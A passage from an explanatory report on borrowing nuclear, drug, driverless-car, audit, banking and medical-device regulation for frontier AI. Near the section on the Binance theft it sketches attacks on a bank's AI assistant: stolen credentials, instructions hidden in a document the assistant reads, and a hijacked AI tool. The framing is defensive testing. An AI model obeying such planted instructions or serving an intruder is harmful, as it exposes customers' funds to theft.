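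Some researchers want to borrow nuclear regulation's risk categories as well as its calculations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys proposals to define categories of risk in advance, set an acceptable threshold for each, and require developers to show that they stay below it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) borrows the practice of ranking safeguards by how much they reduce risk, and applies it to training data, models, products and the wider world. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities by how far the harm from an accident could spread, starting from the amount of radioactive material inside. AI regulators' closest equivalent is the amount of computation used in training, which is a much worse guide to the possible harm.

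### Nuclear power: peer review

The utilities also responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, examine each plant, grade it and brief the chief executive. The grades are confidential, but a bad one has consequences. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the industry's mutual insurer covers only INPO members and uses the inspections to set premiums. INPO once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by passing damning information to the NRC.

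Camacho (2026), *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". It also cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The modelling is decent evidence that INPO helped, though plants had other reasons to improve after 1979, including a stricter NRC.

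James Ellis, who used to run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), doubts that other industries can copy it. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) lists the conditions that helped: a crisis that threatened every company, regional utilities that competed little, nearly identical technology, and no trade secrets to protect. Frontier AI developers compete fiercely and guard their methods, so they would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect their training runs. Even nuclear start-ups are hesitating to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for suppliers.

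Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful that bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, can use the companies' expertise. Developers could probably share information about attacks and escaped agents without revealing much about how they train models. Grading one another would be harder. The grades given by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) carry weight partly because an insurer and a regulator back them.

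### Medicines: proof that it works

Before a company can sell a new medicine, it has to show that the medicine works for a stated use and that the benefits outweigh the harms. It usually tests the drug on 20 to 100 people to find a tolerable dose, and then on a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to help. In the last stage, often with 300 to 3,000 patients, researchers randomly assign some to the drug and others to a placebo or an existing treatment. Regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after approval, because even 3,000 patients are too few to reveal rare ones.

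The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why the random comparison matters. In the 1980s, doctors gave two drugs, encainide and flecainide, to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often precede sudden death. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. A good score on an AI benchmark could mislead a buyer in the same way.

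Surveillance of medicines after approval has a weaker record. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004. The decisive evidence that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes came from a trial testing whether it prevented bowel polyps. Doctors' reports are poor at detecting such harm because many patients would have had heart attacks without the drug.

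A grid company could test its control-room assistant with a randomized trial, as drug makers test medicines. It could randomly choose which shifts use the assistant, first in a simulator and then on quiet days, and compare the staff's mistakes with and without it. The underlying model would be much harder to test this way because it has no single use for which to prove a benefit. A trial also could not measure the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Most victims would never have used the model, so comparing users with non-users would not measure this harm, and nobody could let the trial run until the harm appeared.

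Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that drug development takes years and changes little from one year to the next. A developer can also make a hosted model more dangerous overnight by changing its safeguards or connecting it to new tools, whereas a drug maker's later actions don't usually make a pill already in the pharmacy more dangerous.

### Driverless cars: counting miles

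California approves driverless cars in stages. A company first tests its cars with a human driver ready to take over, then without one, and needs a further permit to offer them to the public. The permits also limit where and in what conditions the cars may drive. The cars accumulate miles as the company moves through these stages, so investigators can calculate how often they crash per mile driven.

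Waymo has by far the best record to examine. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo made the comparison itself, and the result depends on which human drivers and roads it chose. But federal rules require companies to report crashes, so outsiders can check at least part of the calculation, and a gap that large would be hard to produce by choosing a favourable benchmark.

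The figure is much weaker evidence about deaths, which are far rarer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than American drivers on average. Waymo has only recently driven about that far, and a single fatal crash would raise the required distance.

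An average can also hide poor performance on a particular kind of road. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it then paused driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. California could withdraw permission for freeways without shutting down the whole service, a useful power that most of the proposals for frontier AI don't include.

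Staged permits would suit the control-room assistant. A regulator could allow it first for planning, then on ordinary days, and only later during storms, with a count of dangerous recommendations at each stage. For a general-purpose model, there is no obvious unit for measuring safety, as there is with miles driven. Its record at drafting letters is no evidence of how safely it would operate breakers, and a billion harmless conversations do little to rule out a catastrophic one. Waymo can also stop its cars within hours because it runs its own fleet, whereas the developer of an open model can't stop the copies other people run.

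### Company accounts: who pays the auditor?

Every public company in America must have an outside auditor check its accounts. The company chooses the auditor, pays it and can dismiss it, an arrangement that POGO's *Accounting's Big Lie* criticizes. The energy company Enron is the standard example of how this can go wrong. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved misleading accounts while collecting about $27 million from Enron in consulting fees, according to Fortune (2012). Employees of the two firms celebrated birthdays and went on holiday together, according to Tech Policy Press. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed within a year.

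Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required a committee of each company's independent directors to hire the auditor. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which writes auditing rules, inspects audit firms and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues' proposed "auditor of auditors" follows this model.

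In 2024 the oversight board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in about 39% of the audits inspected. The inspectors mostly pick risky audits, and a poor audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Critics think the board is too gentle. *Remember Enron?* (2020), a piece on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, claims that the board largely serves to hide problems from the public.

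Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested an alternative. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* notes that the reports became less reliable when factories chose and paid the auditors. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. This is the best available evidence for the random assignment and pooled funding proposed for AI auditors.

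A pollution auditor can take meter readings and compare them with a legal limit. A financial auditor has accounting standards and can confirm a company's cash balance with its bank. Auditors of frontier AI have few comparable outside records, apart from cloud providers' logs of computing power. Paying these auditors independently of the companies they audit would make them more willing to report problems, but would not make the problems easier to find.

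In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) proposes having insurers assess AI developers. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that judged a developer too leniently would lose its own money. The government would then mainly check that insurers could pay, which requires much less knowledge of AI than supervising verifiers does. Insurers might also care about ordinary failures, such as bad advice in a control room, which the bills in Congress mostly don't cover. Weil concedes that this wouldn't work for the worst catastrophes, because no insurer could pay for them and so premiums wouldn't reflect them. He would keep public oversight for those risks.

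### RAND's study of security rules

All these mechanisms need somebody with the staff and authority to run them. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied what makes such arrangements work. Their RAND study covers how developers protect models from theft, misuse and tampering, not how the models behave. They compared American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, healthcare and electricity (they say seven but list eight), interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and cybersecurity, and reviewed the literature.

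They concluded that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. If any of these is weak, companies comply less. The US health department, for example, at first relied largely on hospitals and insurers to assess their own protection of patient records, and found widespread failures when it began auditing them. Its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. Defence contractors also vouched for their own cybersecurity, and audits in 2019 found that many lacked basic controls.

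The study sketches three regimes for AI:

| Regime | Who must comply | Main checks | Strongest sanctions | Security RAND expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, audits, attempted break-ins by government hackers | Fines, suspension of training or release | High |
| Approval for federal use | Developers that want federal agencies as customers | Outside assessors, regular scans | Loss of approval | Medium |
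| Industry certification | Developers that join a consortium | Outside auditors, regular scans | Loss of certificate, publicity | Medium to low |

A fourth option, self-regulation with some government help, would burden companies least but also protect the public least. Mitch and colleagues don't choose among the four options, because the choice depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Their ratings are judgements, because they had too little data to say which existing regime produced the best security. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies. The study's strongest evidence is against letting companies certify themselves, and it counts against Anthropic's October draft bill, which would let evaluators certify themselves.

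### Supervise the company or approve each model?

Drug regulators approve products. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI needs something closer to bank supervision, which covers the whole company. Their rules would apply to any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whatever models it trains.

Some critics think rules triggered by the amount of computation used to train a model target the wrong thing. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding because it spent longer working on each answer. It almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If dangerous behaviour triggered the rules instead, developers would have a reason not to look for it. Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might combine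 a capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens with a weaker model that knows about them.

Company-wide rules also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. A developer would report at regular intervals, and before major decisions, on any dangerous abilities it had found. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some companies to try splitting their spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rules, but think courts could deal with this as they do in banking and labour law.

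The argument for gates on each model is that supervisors can watch a problem for a long time without stopping it, whereas a gate forces somebody to decide by a certain date. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, for example, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved warnings against it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers first notify the government of large training runs, later assess the risks before each run, and perhaps eventually need approval, as companies already do for rocket launches.

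Approval before launch and continuous supervision are easier to combine than the debate suggests. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal already has developers disclose major decisions, so requiring approval would mainly add the power to refuse. That power is most valuable for irreversible steps, above all publishing a model's files. For a hosted model that the developer can withdraw or repair, continuous supervision probably does more good than a single examination before launch.

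Bank-style supervision also works only while a few large companies make all the dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they don't have a very good answer if much smaller developers catch up. In that case, they would want massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

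## Why is it hard to apply such a regime in finance?

The methods banks use to check their mathematical models work best on a model that produces a number and whose workings the bank can inspect. A general-purpose AI model often meets neither condition. Some of the worst risks also arise between banks, where no single bank's tests would find them. Finance has these problems even though it should be one of the easier sectors in which to test AI. Large banks have long employed people to check their models, supervisors examine those people's work, and regulators in Britain and the EU can now oversee some of the technology companies that many banks use.

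### How a bank checks a credit score

Banks check a model by examining its conceptual soundness, comparing its predictions with outcomes, and monitoring it in use. They also rely on "effective challenge", which, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), requires the people who question a model to have expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get something changed.

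A bank might use a credit-scoring model for personal loans. The model weighs factors such as income, existing debt and missed payments to estimate the probability that an applicant will default within a year. To check the model's conceptual soundness, a validator asks where the data came from, whether the borrowers in it resemble today's applicants, and whether each weight makes sense. A weight that makes applicants look safer for having missed payments, for example, is probably a mistake.

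A year later, the validator can compare predictions with outcomes. Suppose the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, so the bank expects 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. Anything from about 172 to 228 defaults would be unremarkable, but 260 would suggest that the model is too optimistic. (Many borrowers default together in a recession, so a careful validator allows a wider range.)

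The bank also watches for changes in who applies. Say 20% of applicants were self-employed when the bank built the model, and 35% are now. A common measure of this drift, the population stability index, adds up (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share) for each group:

(0.35 − 0.20) × ln(0.35/0.20) + (0.65 − 0.80) × ln(0.65/0.80) ≈ 0.115

By a common rule of thumb, a bank investigates when the index passes 0.1 and considers rebuilding the model when it passes 0.25.

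### The same checks on a general-purpose model

Now suppose the bank uses a developer's general-purpose model for small-business loans. The model reads a firm's accounts and correspondence and writes a three-page memo. A loan officer reads the memo and decides whether to make the loan.

The validator can't say much about conceptual soundness, because the developer won't disclose its training data in detail and nobody can explain what most of the model's billions of weights do. The unknown training data also makes tests on old cases unreliable. Suppose the validator gives the model the 2022 accounts of 500 firms, 40 of which later failed, and the model flags 35 of the 40. It may have done so well because it read about those failures during training. The validator could use only loans made after the training ended, but few of those will have had time to go bad, and the developer may replace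 the model before they do.

A memo also has no single output to compare with an outcome. A loan can go bad even if every sentence in the memo was right, and the officer may have ignored the memo. The bank could pay experts to check memos for factual errors. If they found no serious ones in 300 independent memos, the 95% upper bound on the share of memos with a serious error would be about 1%. That would show that the model reads accounts accurately, but not that its judgement of a business is sound.

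Monitoring is harder because letters and emails don't fall into fixed groups whose shares the bank can track. The bank could count how often loan officers correct the memos, but fewer corrections might mean that the memos had improved or that the officers had stopped reading them closely.

The bank's validator may have the expertise and independence for effective challenge, but has no authority over the developer. A validator who finds that the model misreads farm accounts can stop the bank from using it for farms, but can't make the developer retrain it.

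The bank could avoid much of this by giving the model a narrower job. If the model only copies turnover, profit and debts from the accounts into an ordinary scoring model, every entry has a right answer, and the validator can check the scores against defaults as before. This would be a sensible place to start, although the bank would lose the model's broader judgement, which may be why it wanted the model.

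### What American regulators expect

For 15 years, American banks followed SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, traces the guidance to the 2008 financial crisis, before which banks had relied on models that underestimated how many losses would occur at the same time.

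On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and an examiners' booklet on model risk. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion, according to Orrick. The new guidance keeps the main checks but describes them more briefly, and it puts less weight on keeping validators organisationally separate from model developers.

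The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance might not have covered the memo-writing model anyway, because it defines a model as a complex method that produces "quantitative estimates".

The exclusion has less legal effect than it seems to, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Orrick advises banks to choose controls for generative AI through their broader risk management. For the memo writer, a bank would presumably name someone responsible for it, test it on the bank's own cases, limit its use and have a way to work without it.

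The American Banker piece argues that the OCC was right to remove a framework that didn't fit language models, but took a risk by not replacing it. It predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests and challenges its AI. That seems fair. Losing a common list of questions matters most to smaller banks, which have fewer people to write their own.

The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December, more than seven months later.

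Bank examiners have already begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, document requests and risk tiers that the agencies' umbrella group published in September.

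The OCC (2026) has also written a framework called "Super Intelligence" for examining banks' use of AI. It covers uses such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and has sections on human control, suppliers, testing and "extensions" to model risk management. The framework therefore fills part of the gap left by the April guidance, though the OCC describes its risk tiers and controls as illustrative.

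Examiners' questions are less effective if banks don't have to answer them. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to formally criticise banks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, is more confident that examiners already have tools they can use.

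### Suppliers that many banks share

Financial regulators have gone further than the AI laws in dealing with the risk that many operators depend on one supplier.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks and other financial firms to manage technology risks, report incidents, test their systems and keep registers of their technology contracts. European authorities can designate a supplier as critical, depending on how many important activities rely on it and how easily its customers could switch. Britain's critical third parties regime took effect in the same month, but the Financial Conduct Authority's *Critical third parties* dates the first designations to 13 July 2026.

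| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The three European financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice |
| Suppliers designated by early December 2026 | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
| What overseers can do | Demand information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations, with fines in some circumstances | Require resilience tests, incident reports and information |

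Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked the British government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Bruce reported that in April the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained of "apparent inertia" at the Treasury. In July the Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

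Amazon, Google and Microsoft are on both lists and sell access to AI models through their clouds. But the British regulators oversee only specific services on which the financial system depends, so a company's listing doesn't mean that anyone is examining the models it sells.

*European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that European officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, who jointly directs DORA oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining, but there is no timetable. A developer might well prefer dealing with one supervisor to answering separate questionnaires from hundreds of banks.

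Designation would allow useful tests of a developer, but not the ones the loan officer needs. Thomas notes in *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* that British regulators can impose enforceable requirements directly on the supplier. They could ask a developer to show that it can move its service to another data centre, restore an earlier version of a model or warn banks promptly about a fault, but they would not check whether the memos are right. The FCA stresses in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* that designation is not authorisation and that oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms. A faulty update that worsens every bank's fraud detector might count as a disruption, but regulators have yet to apply the rules to such a case.

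*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also raises the concern that European regulators may have limited control over American companies. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend their use of its service, which would be drastic if the firms had no replacement. Both regimes also leave banks responsible for managing their suppliers, so banks are responsible for models they can't inspect.

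### When AI agents sell together

Banks and funds that share a model could also make the same decision at the same time. Economists call this herding, and it can turn a modest fall in prices into a crash.

Suppose ten funds each hold £100 million of the same bond. On a bad day, each fund's AI agent has a 10% chance of selling the whole holding, and every £100 million sold lowers the price by 1%. If the agents decide independently, five or more of them sell on about one bad day in 600. If all ten run on the same model and always reach the same decision, they all sell on one bad day in ten, and the price falls by 10%.

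| Ten agents | Average sales on a bad day | Chance that at least five sell | Chance that all ten sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding independently | £100 million | 0.16% | One in ten billion |
| Always deciding alike | £100 million | 10% | 10% |

An evaluator who tested the agents one at a time would find the same 10% chance of selling in both markets, and would see the difference only by testing them together. Even if only five of the funds shared a model, the chance of at least five selling would still be about 10%.

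Agents built on different models can herd too, if one agent's sale pushes the price down far enough to trigger the next. Suppose the first agent sells once the price has fallen by 2%, the second at 3%, and so on up to 11%. If an outside shock takes 2% off the price, each sale takes off another 1% and triggers the next agent, until the fall reaches 12%. If each sale moved the price by only half as much, the first would bring the fall to 2.5%, which is too small to trigger the second agent, and the selling would stop.

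The Bank of England is working with other countries on simulations to find the conditions in which AI trading agents might herd and make market stress worse. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor, explains in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the simulations could also test remedies, such as giving agents goals that take account of public policy. She described plans in April but no results. At that time, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but it warned that the risk could rise rapidly.

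Funds that share a model may still trade differently, because they give it different instructions, data and limits. Traders also herd without AI. In August 2007, for example, several funds with similar mathematical strategies lost heavily within days as they sold the same shares. A useful simulation therefore has to compare AI agents with the traders and programs they would replace, as well as with an ideal market in which everyone decides independently.

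### Rehearsing an attack

Britain's financial authorities already use a demanding test called CBEST to check banks' defences against hackers. A bank and its regulators choose its most important services, specialists work out who might attack them and how, and hired testers imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems. The bank then has to fix the weaknesses the testers find. The test covers staff, software and procedures together, which a test of an AI model can't do.

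CBEST normally covers one firm at a time, but an AI-assisted attack might hit many. According to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, the Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and a similar scheme called STAR-FS, with more emphasis on disruption at several firms at once.

On 15 May 2026 the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier models and cyberattacks. They judged that such models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They set no new requirements, but told firms to make sure boards understand the risk, to repair flaws faster, to manage suppliers, to limit what an intruder could reach, and to be ready to recover.

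Repairing software flaws can also cause problems. In a letter to the Treasury Committee in July, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, warned that the number of flaws AI finds could threaten the system even if nobody exploits them, because banks and suppliers would have to change their software faster and would make more mistakes. Bailey (2026) is considering whether critical services need stronger ways to recover, such as rebuilding computers from scratch in an isolated environment, or a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service.

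Bailey also wrote that success in simulated networks did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended real targets. That is still true, but GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Zero Energy have since narrowed the gap.

Testers need models as good as the attackers' to rehearse such attacks realistically. This is difficult for British banks because a foreign company or government decides when they can use some of their best defensive tools. JPMorganChase was among the first to get Claude Mythos Preview in April, while British banks had to wait. The American export ban in June then kept them from using Mythos 5 too. Bailey accepted that some restriction on the most powerful models helps to manage the danger, but called for more international cooperation.

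### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's own investigation, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

Tests of the model inside such a tool would probably miss this danger. Suppose a bank's assistant helps staff prepare payments and has answered 10,000 honest questions correctly. An intruder with an employee's stolen password asks which payments go through without a second approval, and the assistant answers that correctly too. The model worked as intended, but it was a mistake to give it so much access and to treat a password as proof of identity.

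An evaluator would have to test the AI assistant together with the controls around it. Testers could log in as an employee whose account had been stolen, hide instructions in a document that the assistant reads, try to move money and see which control stops them. CBEST testers could do this if the bank and its regulators included AI tools among the systems to attack.

Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element in the theft was the hijacked tool, one of Binance's own AI tools, and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, keeping the best hacking models away from the thieves would not have prevented the theft. Limiting what the tool could do, and what anyone could do through it, would have been more likely to stop it.

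## Why is it hard to apply such a regime in health?

Bank examiners can ask about any model a bank uses, but medical device regulators have authority only over products intended for a medical purpose, which a general-purpose model may not have. Doctors and patients still ask such models medical questions. Researchers have also tested this use and found that a model can do very well on medical cases by itself and still be little help to a patient.

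### One model in three products

Three companies could build products on the same general-purpose model, and the law would treat the three products very differently. One company might sell a chatbot to the public, another software that listens to consultations and writes the doctor's notes, and the third software that reads X-rays and drafts the radiologist's report.

| Product | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
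|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for the public | In practice, no review as a device | Not a device if the maker gives it no medical purpose | Much the same as the EU |
| Note-taking tool | Often administrative software, not a device | Depends on whether its summaries are meant to guide treatment | NHS England thinks it is probably a device if it writes summaries |
| Draft X-ray reports | A device that needs authorisation | A device that usually needs an outside assessment | A device |

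In American law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, so makers choose their words carefully. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users upload their medical records. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) notes that many people were already giving the chatbot their test results and asking about symptoms. OpenAI states that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Anthropic's terms for its health product are similar, and both companies disclaim liability for the accuracy of the answers, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital*.

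A disclaimer doesn't settle whether a product is a medical device. Under the federal rule in eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also infer intent from the product's design, how the company distributes it, and the company's knowledge that people use it for unadvertised purposes. Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that ChatGPT Health is a device because OpenAI knows that people ask it for medical advice and hasn't designed it to stop them.

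The law firm Mintz (2023) took the opposite view, that knowing about medical use is not enough unless the company promotes or encourages it. That seems too generous to developers. The rule's exemption protects a company whose device is already authorised, or exempt from review, when health care providers use it for something new. It doesn't obviously protect a chatbot that the FDA has never reviewed and that patients use by themselves. But under the rule, knowledge only *may* show intent, so the FDA can choose not to act, and so far it hasn't acted against these chatbots. It has a practical reason for restraint, since on a strict reading nearly every general-purpose chatbot would be a medical device.

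Note-taking tools are closer to the boundary between administrative software and medical devices. The FDA has treated some documentation software as administrative support. In April 2025 guidance, NHS England took a stricter view: software that only transcribes speech is probably not a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is. The stricter view makes sense. If a patient mentions that she has stopped taking her blood thinner and the summary omits this, the next doctor may prescribe as if she were still taking it.

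### When advice to a doctor isn't a device

In 2016, Congress also excluded some software that advises clinicians from medical device regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let that professional review the basis for each recommendation rather than rely mainly on the software.

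A language model can formally meet the last condition without meeting it in practice. It can give reasons and cite guidelines for its advice, but those reasons may not reflect how it reached the advice, and a busy doctor may not check them. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 does not address AI specifically, but it says that software for urgent decisions may fail the condition because the doctor has no time to review the reasons.

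The guidance also made the FDA more lenient. The agency will now generally not act against software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one is clinically appropriate. It may also not act against a tool that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a suggested diagnosis. The same model would count as a device if it analyzed the X-ray directly.

The exclusion covers only advice to health professionals. The FDA's page on the guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. To stay outside device regulation, a chatbot for patients therefore has to rely on having no medical purpose, even though patients are less able than doctors to spot a bad answer.

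### Has the FDA authorised a language model?

In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. But nine months earlier the FDA had cleared UpDoc, an app that its maker calls the first medical device with a language model that talks to patients, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

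Both statements may be defensible. The UpDoc app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor sets the plan, the patient reports blood glucose by voice or text, and the app calculates the dose. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm determines the dose. The FDA classed the app as a drug dose calculator. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists no clinical studies, describes tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, and never mentions a language model. It also requires later updates to keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose.

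Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out that the main danger in such a design is the model passing on the wrong facts. If a patient says her glucose is 240 and the model records 140, the algorithm will calculate the wrong dose even though it is working correctly. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, could not tell in June whether the maker's announcement referred to this clearance or to a newer one.

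The FDA is also clearing imaging tools with narrow outputs. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that the agency cleared a tool built on a "foundation model", a broadly trained model that companies adapt to particular tasks. The tool marks suspected abnormalities on an X-ray, so testers can compare each mark with what experts see. Software that writes the whole report is much harder to check. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from late November, says that Harrison.ai's report-drafting software has been given breakthrough status, which brings more help from the FDA, but has not been cleared. In the company's pilot study, the drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In internal tests, they included, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. A hospital would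 also need to know how many false findings the drafts added.

By early December 2026, the FDA had apparently cleared at least one device that contained a language model, but none that used a language model to make its medical judgements.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2024 to discuss generative AI devices, and again in November 2025 to consider those for mental health. At the second meeting, experts worried about people who turn to unregulated chatbots for therapy. OpenAI has disclosed that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. Steptoe notes that the FDA has authorised no AI device for mental health.

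In August 2026 the FDA published a non-binding discussion paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the paper's grid, which rates a product by what it does and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. The scale for what a product does ranges from a health risk score to software that prescribes by itself, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA doesn't specify in the paper how much evidence it would require for each part of the grid.

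The FDA suggests assessing generative AI medical devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, with exams, supervision and public reporting, because nobody could test every possible question and answer. Device makers would have to test the finished product. Developers of the underlying models could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about them, which device makers could cite in their applications. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists monitoring options including repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real use, and watching for drift.

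More than 500 comments gave conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job (Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*). Covington warns that formal policy could take years. The main guidance took several years after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019.

The FDA already accepts a lot of uncertainty about AI devices, so accepting more would be a bigger concession than it sounds. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that of 1,357 authorised AI devices, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Most devices reach the American market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older one, whereas a new drug normally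 needs clinical trials.

### Two laws in Europe, a test programme in Britain

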